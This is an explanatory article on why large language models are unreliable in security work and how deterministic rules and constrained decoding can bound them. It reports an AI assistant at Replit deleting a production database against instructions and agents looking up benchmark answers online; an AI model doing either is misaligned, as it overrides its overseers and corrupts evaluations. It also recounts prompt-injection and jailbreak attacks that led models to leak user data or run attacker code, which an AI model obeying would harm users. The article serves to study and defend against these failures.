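# Reliability of large language models in security-critical work and the case for deterministic constraints

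## The argument for fixed rules around language models

A large language model is a program that takes a text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by choosing one token after another. Most applications choose by sampling, which means drawing each token at random with better odds for the more probable ones, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, files or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Calls to these tools have effects outside the conversation, so mistakes can do more harm. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

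Language models now write code that companies run, search software for vulnerabilities and operate accounts on behalf of users. Some critics hold that training alone will never make them dependable enough for such work. They argue that security has to come from deterministic constraints, which are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model's judgement, with the same verdict on the same input every time. An incident at the software company Replit illustrates how such a rule differs from an instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions that forbade this. Those instructions were just more text for the model to process. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete, the database software would have rejected the command whatever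 the model wrote.

### Premises and conclusion

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The outputs of a language model are sometimes wrong.
2. An attacker who can put text in front of the model can steer its outputs.
3. Security depends on the worst case an attacker can find, not on the average case.
4. Dependable security must therefore come from rules outside the model, which hold whatever the model writes.

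Hardly anyone disputes that language models' outputs are sometimes wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained an invented court quotation and references to works that do not exist, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. But "sometimes" can mean different things. In an example from *The Price of Intelligence* (Russinovich, Salem and colleagues), a model might recall a fact in 99 draws out of 100, or it might recall the fact for 99 percent of the ways a person could plausibly ask.

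Two essays by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus give evidence that attackers can steer a model. *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese*, from October 2024, describes an attack by researchers in San Diego and Singapore. The researchers took a plain request to extract the personal information in a conversation and used an algorithm to turn it into what looks to a person like random characters. The model still followed the request and put the user's details into a web address that belonged to the attackers. Marcus complained that after years of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its built-in safeguards) the industry still had no robust response.

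The second essay, *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (August 2025), moves from chatbots to agents that write code. Marcus wrote it with Nathan Hamiel, a research director at Kudelski Security, after the Black Hat security conference. It concentrates on prompt injection, in which text placed in material a model reads makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. In an early case that took no technical skill, a software developer told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each offer legally binding. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Prompt injection is more dangerous with coding agents because they can run commands on the developer's machine. At Black Hat, two Nvidia researchers showed how an attacker could hide an instruction in a public code repository, far to the right of the visible window,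 and have the agent carry it out once a user downloaded the code. Marcus and Hamiel call the unreliability of language models "apparently inherent" and doubt that any number of patches could keep up with the variations on these attacks.

Hamiel calls his remedy Refrain, Restrict, Trap, which means keeping language models out of high-risk uses, limiting what they can read and execute, and monitoring their inputs and outputs for attacks. Only the limits are plainly a deterministic constraint, since the monitor may itself be a language model. The essay's most dramatic demonstration supports those limits better than it supports any claim about models. Hamiel and a colleague, Nils Amiet, attacked CodeRabbit, a popular AI code-review tool, by placing a configuration file in a repository. The file caused one of the tools that CodeRabbit calls to run their code on CodeRabbit's system, where they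 obtained keys with write access to more than a million repositories. They did not need to trick the model, because a conventional tool ran their code with far too many permissions.

Computer security in general depends on the worst case. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that a reliable program has to keep working despite random errors, while a secure one has to work against an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time. The programmer Simon Willison applied this principle to language models early. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) wrote that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is no good because attackers will find the 1 percent gap. If every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability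 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 percent, and in 500 attempts with probability above 99 percent. If the 1 percent consists of particular phrasings that always work, an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it.

Willison argued in 2022 that the only trustworthy approach would be a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input. Two position papers from February 2026 make a broader case for hard rules. Livshits (2026), of Imperial College London, argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that probabilistic checkers cannot secure probabilistically generated code, and calls for hard limits on what code a model may produce. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that only deterministic software outside the model can guarantee that an agent never carries out an action its policy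 forbids.

In April 2026, Marcus praised the design of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, crediting its success to the deterministic program around its language model. Leaked source code had revealed a central component of 3,167 lines, consisting largely of one IF-THEN construction with 486 branch points. Marcus was writing more about performance than security, and also called this part of the code a mess. Messy code is a drawback for security because someone has to be able to read a rule to vouch for it.

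### The case for living with some error

Models are improving quickly, and some now withstand many attacks. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison reports on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who let strangers email an assistant that held secrets and ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Its prompt included an instruction never to reveal credentials in response to an email's contents. Nobody extracted the secret in 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate would be below roughly one in 2,000, with 95 percent confidence. They were probably not quite a fair sample, since an attacker after a real prize would keep looking for a method nobody had tried.

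Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. The most recent leading models broke the rules of the task markedly less often than older ones, but overall reliability rose only a little. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed on others. The tests did not include attackers.

People err too, and attackers manipulate them. Humans contributed to 62 percent of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists phishing and other social engineering among the frequent causes. On a related point, the programmer Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), argues that developers have always been responsible for the code they merge, whoever or whatever wrote it. The comparison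 with people is fair, but it does not count against fixed rules, because organisations already apply such rules to their staff, such as restricting what each account can reach and requiring a second signature on large payments.

For many jobs a low error rate is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. Willison conceded in 2022 that a defence that is 95 percent effective may be enough for some applications. Other branches of engineering have always worked with materials that vary, and Fowler, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, wonders whether software is now joining them. *The Economist* made the same comparison with Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust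 their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, mostly agrees about software in general but rejects the approach for security. Extra iron protects a bridge against a weak girder, but it does much less against an attacker who can search for the one joint that will fail. The objection to fixed rules therefore holds where no attacker has a reason to try, but the argument for fixed rules was never very strong in those cases.

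### Deterministic, correct, reliable, secure

Much of this dispute conflates determinism, correctness, reliability and security, though a program can have some of these properties without the others. A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. One that adds 1 to every correct sum is deterministic but always wrong. Nobody could rely on it for bookkeeping, and a thief who knew about the error could profit from it.

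An output is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what a program, answer or action must satisfy. A language model that gets a sum right once and then wrong on the next three runs has produced one correct answer, but it is not deterministic or reliable, and the correct answer is no evidence that the model is secure.

Pan and colleagues define reliability as performing an intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with evidence to back the claim. A model that puts 998 of every 1,000 customer emails in the right folder, month after month, may well be reliable enough for a help desk. It still misfiles two in every 1,000, a rerun might misfile a different two, and one carefully written email might cause it to send confidential messages to the wrong place. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system detects that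 its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a person, so a reliable system need not answer every time.

A system is secure if an attacker cannot cause the outcomes its owner wants to prevent. Suppose a program answers every question by tossing a coin, holds no secrets and cannot send or change anything. An attacker cannot use it to steal or damage anything, but it is also useless.

The most important case for the argument is a deterministic system that works well for its honest users but is insecure. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe one from a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed. A criminal with a card encoder discovered that he could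 replace the account number on his own card with somebody else's, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. The check ran as designed, but it only compared the typed PIN with the one on the card, and nothing tied that PIN to the account number.

The critics explain why a language model cannot supply a guarantee, meaning a statement that holds for every input its assumptions cover, as opposed to a measured success rate. But their argument does not establish that any particular rule supplies one, or that the rule guarantees the right thing. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design does not prevent a user with permission to send email from sending harmful email.

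### Where a rule can act

Software can apply a rule at four points. Take an agent that reads invoices arriving by email and pays them.

- **While the model writes.** Software can block, at each step, every token that cannot lead to an output the rule allows. This is constrained decoding. It can ensure that the amount field contains a number, though possibly the wrong number.
- **On the finished output.** A separate program can check that the items on the invoice add up to the total. When the output is code, the check may be a scan, a test or a mathematical proof.
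- **On an action.** A gate between the model and the bank can refuse any payment above 500 euros that a person has not approved. A small trusted component that checks every security-relevant action against a policy before it happens is a reference monitor.
- **On the movement of data.** Software can label everything from the email as untrusted and forbid an account number with that label from becoming the payee, however small the payment. This is information-flow control.

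A forged invoice for 400 euros whose figures add up would pass the first three of these rules, and only the label on the account number would stop it.

Such a check is sound if it never passes anything that violates its rule, and complete if it never rejects anything that satisfies it. Suppose a web forum bans HTML tags from posts because an attacker could use them to plant a script. Every tag begins with `<`, so a check that rejects all posts containing `<` is sound. It is not complete, because it also rejects the harmless remark that 3 < 5. A check that rejects only posts containing the exact text `<script>` is complete, because every post it rejects does break the rule. But it is unsound, because it passes `<SCRIPT>`, which browsers treat the same way. Willison recalls that forums in the 2000s often stripped out anything that looked like a tag, which made it impossible to discuss HTML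 on them.

Designers of security rules generally put soundness first and tolerate some lost work. Bhattarai and Vu, for example, accept that their rules may occasionally block legitimate actions. But a check that rejects everything is also sound, so anyone comparing defences for agents needs to measure both the attacks that got through and task utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

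## Why outputs vary between runs and why some are wrong

Engineers can remove nearly all the variation between runs of a language model, though this makes the model somewhat slower. Removing the errors is much harder, and theorists disagree about whether it is possible to remove them all.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At temperature 1 these stay unchanged. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at temperature 2 about 47, 33 and 19 percent. As the temperature falls towards 0, the leading token's share approaches 100 percent, so at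 temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token every time.

On real servers, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make every run identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, so a small early difference can change everything after it.

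Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes an enormous number of sums, and a tiny difference in them can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

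Thinking Machines found that outputs vary between runs because the number of other people using the server varies. A server handles requests in batches, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which a user can neither see nor control. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. After Thinking Machines rewrote three operations so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 test completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had made little effort to optimise the new code.

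Outputs can also vary between runs because a provider can replace the model behind a service at any time. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that such updates change a model's behaviour even at temperature 0, but it gives no measurements. A system approved on the basis of last year's tests may therefore be untested in its current form.

Rewording a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", can also change the output. Fixing the server won't prevent this, because the model is receiving a different input. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in their tests, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists scores from 0.76 to 0.96 for 15 agents.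 An agent that scores 0.76 succeeds about a quarter less often when tasks are reworded. Surprisingly, most of the agents were less affected when the researchers deliberately made some of their tools fail. Rewording reduced accuracy more in open-ended web research than in customer service, where an agent has only a few actions to choose from.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Even if an operator does all this engineering and gets the same output every time, that output can still be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. A fully deterministic version would have given the same date every time, quite possibly one of those three, and a user who checked the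 answer by asking again would have had no sign that it was wrong.

Agreement between different models is not strong evidence of correctness either. Trail of Bits gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 a function in the programming language C that adds 1 to a whole number, and asked them to translate it into Python. All three produced the same translation. But whole numbers in Python can grow without limit, while in C they have a maximum, and the language does not define what happens when a program exceeds it. None of the models mentioned this. The translation is fine if the original program's numbers never come near the maximum, but it introduces a bug if another part of the program relies on what a particular compiler does when they exceed it. The request did not specify which behavior was required, and making the models repeatable would not have supplied that information.

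### Is error inherent?

Marcus and Hamiel suspect that the unreliability of language models is inherent. Two bodies of theory bear on this, and they prove different things.

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, study hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), noted that a model that gives every string some probability will obviously produce a false one sometimes, so the interesting question is how often. The 2025 paper answers this for base models, which have been pretrained to imitate a huge body of text but not yet trained further to be helpful. It generously assumes that everything in the training text is true.

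It then compares generating statements with judging them. The judge faces a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

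Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the judge's threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The proof covers the two ways the judge can go wrong. It can accept an error, which adds 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate, or 1/|E| after doubling, and the model generates each accepted error with a probability higher than 1/|E|. It can also reject valid statements because the model gives them low probabilities. If such statements make up a large share of the training text, low-probability statements must make up a similar share of a well-calibrated model's output. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of the low-probability share must be errors.

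For example, |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the judge can only guess at random, so the misjudgement rate is close to one half and the bound puts the model's error rate close to 100 percent. The paper estimates how many birthdays are missing by counting those that appear exactly once, a method adapted from Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower that figure by only about two percentage points, plus δ. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text.

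The bound permits an error rate of zero if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it imitates the training text very poorly, so its δ is large. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Some errors also go away when the model improves. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably finds one.

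Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that finished models still state to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is higher than the zero for declining only if p is above 0.9. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

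In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove more broadly, and by a different method, that the correct answers can be defined so that every language model gets some wrong. They treat a language model as any computable function from text to text, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They number all the models and all the possible inputs, then define the correct answer to input 0 to differ from the output of model 0, the correct answer to input 1 to differ from the output of model 1, and so on. Each model is then wrong on the input that shares its number. The result is stronger if the correct answer to each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number. Model 7, for example, is then wrong on input 7 and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors.

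Better training cannot get round this theorem, but it also applies to hand-written rules and to the deterministic software that critics want to put around the model, because these are computable functions too. The theorem therefore gives no more reason to distrust language models in general than to distrust that software. The software can still be reliable because each program has a narrow job. A program that only checks whether a payment exceeds 500 euros can be right every time. The general proof also uses an artificial ground truth that Xu and colleagues construct to contradict the models, though they give another version for orderings, which are closer to real questions about rankings.

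Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but doubt that it matters in practice, because even an infinite set of inputs can be very improbable. Suppose users send the first input on the list half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every input after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many inputs but on only about one request in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a developer can make the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. That is reassuring for a help desk, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random and can deliberately send the twenty-first input.

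Xu and colleagues' conclusion is also weaker if a model may decline to answer. Under their definition, "I don't know" is an error unless it happens to be the one correct output. If it is always acceptable, a model can avoid every falsehood by declining every question, though the theorem still rules out a model that answers everything correctly. So a developer can reduce false answers by accepting more refusals, much as a sound check rejects some harmless inputs to ensure safety.

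How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on how well the model can identify its own likely errors. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then measured how often a solved task had a higher rating than a failed one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The 15 agents in Princeton's tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them, which solved 80 percent of its tasks, scores 0.54. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to when it should decline, though there are other ways to decide.

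### Chains of steps and repeated tries

Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. If a job needs all n steps to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 94.3 percent of steps right will complete a ten-step job about 56 percent of the time (0.943¹⁰).

Repeated tries, by contrast, raise the chance of success when one success is enough, as it is for an attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the job with a 56 percent chance of success, three tries raise that chance to about 91 percent. This helps only if something, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, can recognise the successful try. Otherwise the user has three answers and no way to choose between them.

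Both formulas assume independence, meaning that a failure at one step or try doesn't change the chance of failure at the next. In a chain of steps, pⁿ can be too pessimistic because an agent may notice a mistake and undo it. A success rate measured on short jobs can also be too optimistic for long ones, because the later steps may be harder.

The assumption can be badly wrong for repeated runs of the same task. For example, two agents might both succeed 80 percent of the time on average, but Agent A has an 80 percent chance on every task, while Agent B always solves four tasks in five and always fails the fifth.

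| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Success on all five runs | 33% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice if a checker can pick out the one good run. Agent B is better for unattended work because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Has consistency kept pace with accuracy?

The metric pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. A single run cannot reveal the gap between them, so Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. They found a substantial gap for every model.

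They also defined a measure called outcome consistency, which is (2p̂ − 1)² averaged over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Their original preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its outcome-consistency figures were too low.

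On the corrected measure, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent would score 0.68 if half its tasks had the same outcome on all five runs and the other half split four to one. The least accurate agent, which is right only 16.7 percent of the time, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Ten agents have accuracies between 28 and 71 percent, and their scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.73, do not rise with accuracy. The four agents with accuracies above 74 percent score higher, at 0.81 to 0.87, partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

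The newest models in the study, from the first half of 2026, were clearly more accurate than the ones they replaced. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. On GAIA, a set of general research tasks involving web browsing and file handling, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8 percent and a consistency of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks, and 79.5 percent and 0.84 on the other. These consistency scores also reflect how much the agent's actions and costs vary. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve the same task.

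So consistency has lagged behind accuracy, at least on these tests and up to mid-2026. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. The Princeton team also found that some agents had looked up the GAIA answers online, so it blocked those sites before producing the final figures.

An agent may take different steps in two successful runs. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so a reviewer who has approved one successful run cannot assume that the next will take the same steps.

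## Blocking forbidden tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding can make some outputs impossible for a model to write, even if the model remains inaccurate and inconsistent. It can guarantee the form of an output, such as valid JSON (a common format for passing data between programs), but guaranteeing that code is secure is much harder. It can also make a model's answers worse, especially when its rules forbid harmless output.

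### How constrained decoding works

The software repeats four steps until the output is complete:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The software finds the tokens that can still lead to an allowed output.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. It draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

If s is the text so far and p(t | s) is the model's probability for the next token t, the software draws t with probability

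q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if some allowed output begins with s followed by t, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(s) is the total probability of the tokens that pass the test. Suppose the invoice agent has written `{"amount": ` and the rule requires a number next. The model gives 50 percent to "about", 30 percent to "4" and 20 percent to "5". The software removes "about", which leaves "4" with 60 percent and "5" with 40 percent.

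The model starts from empty text, which can lead to an allowed output, and the software accepts only tokens that keep an allowed output possible. It accepts the special token that ends the output only when the text is already an allowed output. Every output the model finishes therefore obeys the rule, whatever the prompt contains. The guarantee does not cover an output that reaches a length limit, because that output may be incomplete.

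The second step is the hard one, and an ordinary compiler cannot do it because it checks only finished programs. It would reject `total = (3 +`, although many valid programs contain that text. For syntax rules, the usual tool is an incremental parser, which reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this approach. The software can also draw a token first, check only that one, and draw again if it fails. This gives the same probabilities as checking the whole vocabulary.

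A very narrow rule can provide real security. Suppose a model sorts a company's incoming email, and the rule allows only the outputs "billing", "technical" and "other". An attacker's email may get the wrong label, but it cannot make the model write out a password. Most useful tasks need a much wider range of outputs, and the rule then has to separate good outputs from bad ones.

### From data formats to program safety

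The simplest common rules describe data formats. A developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the type of value each holds, and the software enforces it. More general rules use a grammar, which defines how symbols combine into well-formed text. A grammar can require every opening bracket to have a closing one, and can describe the syntax of a database query or a whole programming language.

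But syntax errors are only a small part of what goes wrong in code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that open-weight models wrote in TypeScript, a widely used language for web software. Of the errors that stopped these programs from compiling, only 6 percent were syntax errors and the other 94 percent were type errors, such as using a number where the program needs text.

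Mündler and colleagues therefore built software that blocks type errors. In one of their examples, a program has stored a number as `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. A grammar would allow `, 10)` next, which is what CodeLlama 34B wrote when unconstrained, but the program would not compile. Their software blocks that continuation but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. It decides by searching for a chain of operations that leads from the type the program has to the type it needs.

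On two sets of short programming tasks, this more than halved compilation errors. But a program with correct types can still compute the wrong result, and the share of working programs rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent in relative terms, which would take a model from 60 percent to about 62 or 63 percent.

Rules about safety are harder again, because they depend on the values a program might handle when it runs. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, present a system that enforces such rules on the programming language C. They give this unfinished function as an example:

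`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The call to `malloc` requests memory and returns a null pointer, which points to nothing, if the request fails. The next statement writes to that memory without checking that the request succeeded. It also divides by `num`, which could be zero. Either mistake leaves the program's behaviour undefined, and nothing the model writes afterwards can repair it. AGDecode should therefore block the write unless earlier code ensures that `x` is not null, and the division unless earlier code ensures that `num` is not zero.

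To decide whether to accept a token, AGDecode treats the unwritten part of the program as a set of holes. It translates the grammar and the safety rules into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a solution to such constraints or shows that none exists. The solver checks whether the holes can be filled so that no run of the finished program breaks a rule. If they can, AGDecode accepts the token. Otherwise, it blocks it.

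Maghera and colleagues prove this method sound and complete, but the proof assumes the solver always reaches an answer. Real solvers sometimes run out of time, and AGDecode can then reject the token, which keeps the check sound but may block good code. It can also accept the token provisionally and check the longer program later, so the model continues writing without the guarantee until a later check succeeds.

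The evaluation used the second option. CodeLlama-13B wrote C functions for 77 tasks at three temperatures, and the solver had five seconds for each check. Between 22 and 25 percent of checks timed out. The solver typically rejected a token in a millisecond or two, but its median time to approve one was between 1.1 and 2 seconds. At that speed, approving a 300-token function one token at a time would take roughly five to ten minutes.

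Many timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, `i + 1`, or a longer name that begins with `i`, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the statement is complete, only one possibility remains and the check is much easier. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking whole statements may be practical where checking every token is not.

AGDecode also ran into dead ends. If the model began a line with `*`, which means "the value at this address", it had to name a pointer next, and often no pointer was safe to use. AGDecode could not go back and delete the `*`. If the model instead wrote `arr` and an unsafe `[` was blocked, it could still turn the line into a check such as `arr == NULL`. The evaluation reports how long the checks took but not how many of the finished functions did their job, so the effect on the code's usefulness is unknown.

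### Enforcing security during generation

Livshits argues that security should be enforced while the model writes, because checking code afterwards is too unreliable. Serious vulnerabilities often lie on paths that a program rarely takes, such as those that handle unusual errors. A tester with a fixed budget will miss many of these paths, and an attacker with a better model or more patience may find them a year later. Formal proofs could cover the paths that testing misses, but many developers who work with language models accept whatever code they get, and Livshits doubts that they would examine a specification any more carefully.

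Livshits instead proposes hard limits. One would require a bounds check before every array access, so that the program could never read or write outside the array. Another would require the program to sanitise every string it puts into a web page by removing or neutralising anything a browser might run as code.

The main difficulty is that most models write from left to right. If a model has written code that reads a user's comment but does not yet sanitise it, the model may still add that step ten lines later. The software therefore cannot classify the program as insecure from the unfinished code alone.

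This is less of an obstacle if the rule applies where the program uses the data. The software can let the model read the comment and carry on, and block only the token that would put the unsanitised comment into the page. AGDecode handles division by zero this way. The difficulty remains when a line's safety depends on later code, such as when a program calls a function before defining it.

Livshits hopes diffusion models will help. These models draft all parts of a text at once and refine the draft over several passes, so software could check a complete function while the model is still working on it. Livshits also expects most repairs to be small. PatchDB, a collection of security fixes, contains many that change only one or two lines. But a one-line fix can depend on facts from elsewhere in the program, such as which strings come from users.

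Livshits does not test the proposal. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) introduced the first method for making diffusion models follow grammars such as those of C++ and JSON, and *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) offers a more reliable one. Both methods enforce syntax, which falls far short of guaranteeing security.

An earlier experiment suggests that seeing the whole program is not enough. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) raised the problem of partial programs and tested both kinds of generation on 91 programming tasks. They wrote security rules for the tasks by hand, as phrases that the code must or must not contain. One rule required `snprintf`, which limits how much text it writes, instead of `sprintf`, which does not.

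The left-to-right method kept several partial programs at once and favoured those that had made progress towards including the required phrases. With CodeLlama-34B, it raised the share of programs that both worked and passed two security scanners from 49 to 61 percent, but lowered the share that worked at all from 82 to 70 percent. The method did not always satisfy the rules, so the software had to generate up to 100 programs per task to collect ten that did.

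The second method, MuCoLa, adjusted all the tokens of a program together. With the model StarCoder2-3B, 46 percent of its programs worked, compared with 78 percent without constraints. MuCoLa often confused similar punctuation marks, such as `[` and `(`, which matters far more in code than in prose. The position of a phrase also caused problems, because a check for a null pointer is useless after the program has used the pointer. MuCoLa is not a diffusion model, so these results do not refute Livshits, but a diffusion model would also need rules that capture order and context.

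### How blocking tokens distorts the output

Constrained decoding checks only whether a token can lead to an allowed output, not how likely the model is to reach one from that token. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it continued without constraints, it would reach an allowed output only 1 percent of the time after A, but every time after B.

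Since both tokens can lead to an allowed output, the software blocks neither, and the model picks A 90 percent of the time. If the model instead wrote freely and the software discarded every forbidden output, the model would produce an allowed output beginning with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one beginning with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Only 0.009/0.109, or about 8 percent, of the allowed outputs would begin with A. Blocking tokens therefore makes A about 11 times as common as it should be, and then forces the model into continuations it would otherwise have chosen only 1 percent of the time.

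The exact correction is simple to state. Let h(s) be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text s, ends with an allowed output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the software should draw token t with probability

p(t | s) × h(s followed by t) / h(s)

In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Computing h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is rarely feasible. Throwing away forbidden outputs and trying again gives the right distribution without computing h, and in this example it would take about nine attempts on average. But if only one output in a million were allowed, it would take about a million attempts.

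Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate h instead. They let the language model write 1,000 outputs freely for each grammar, record which ones are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. The results were four to five times closer to the right distribution than those from blocking alone, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Generation took at most 25 percent longer. The correction only reweights tokens that the parser already allows, so a poor estimate cannot break the guarantee.

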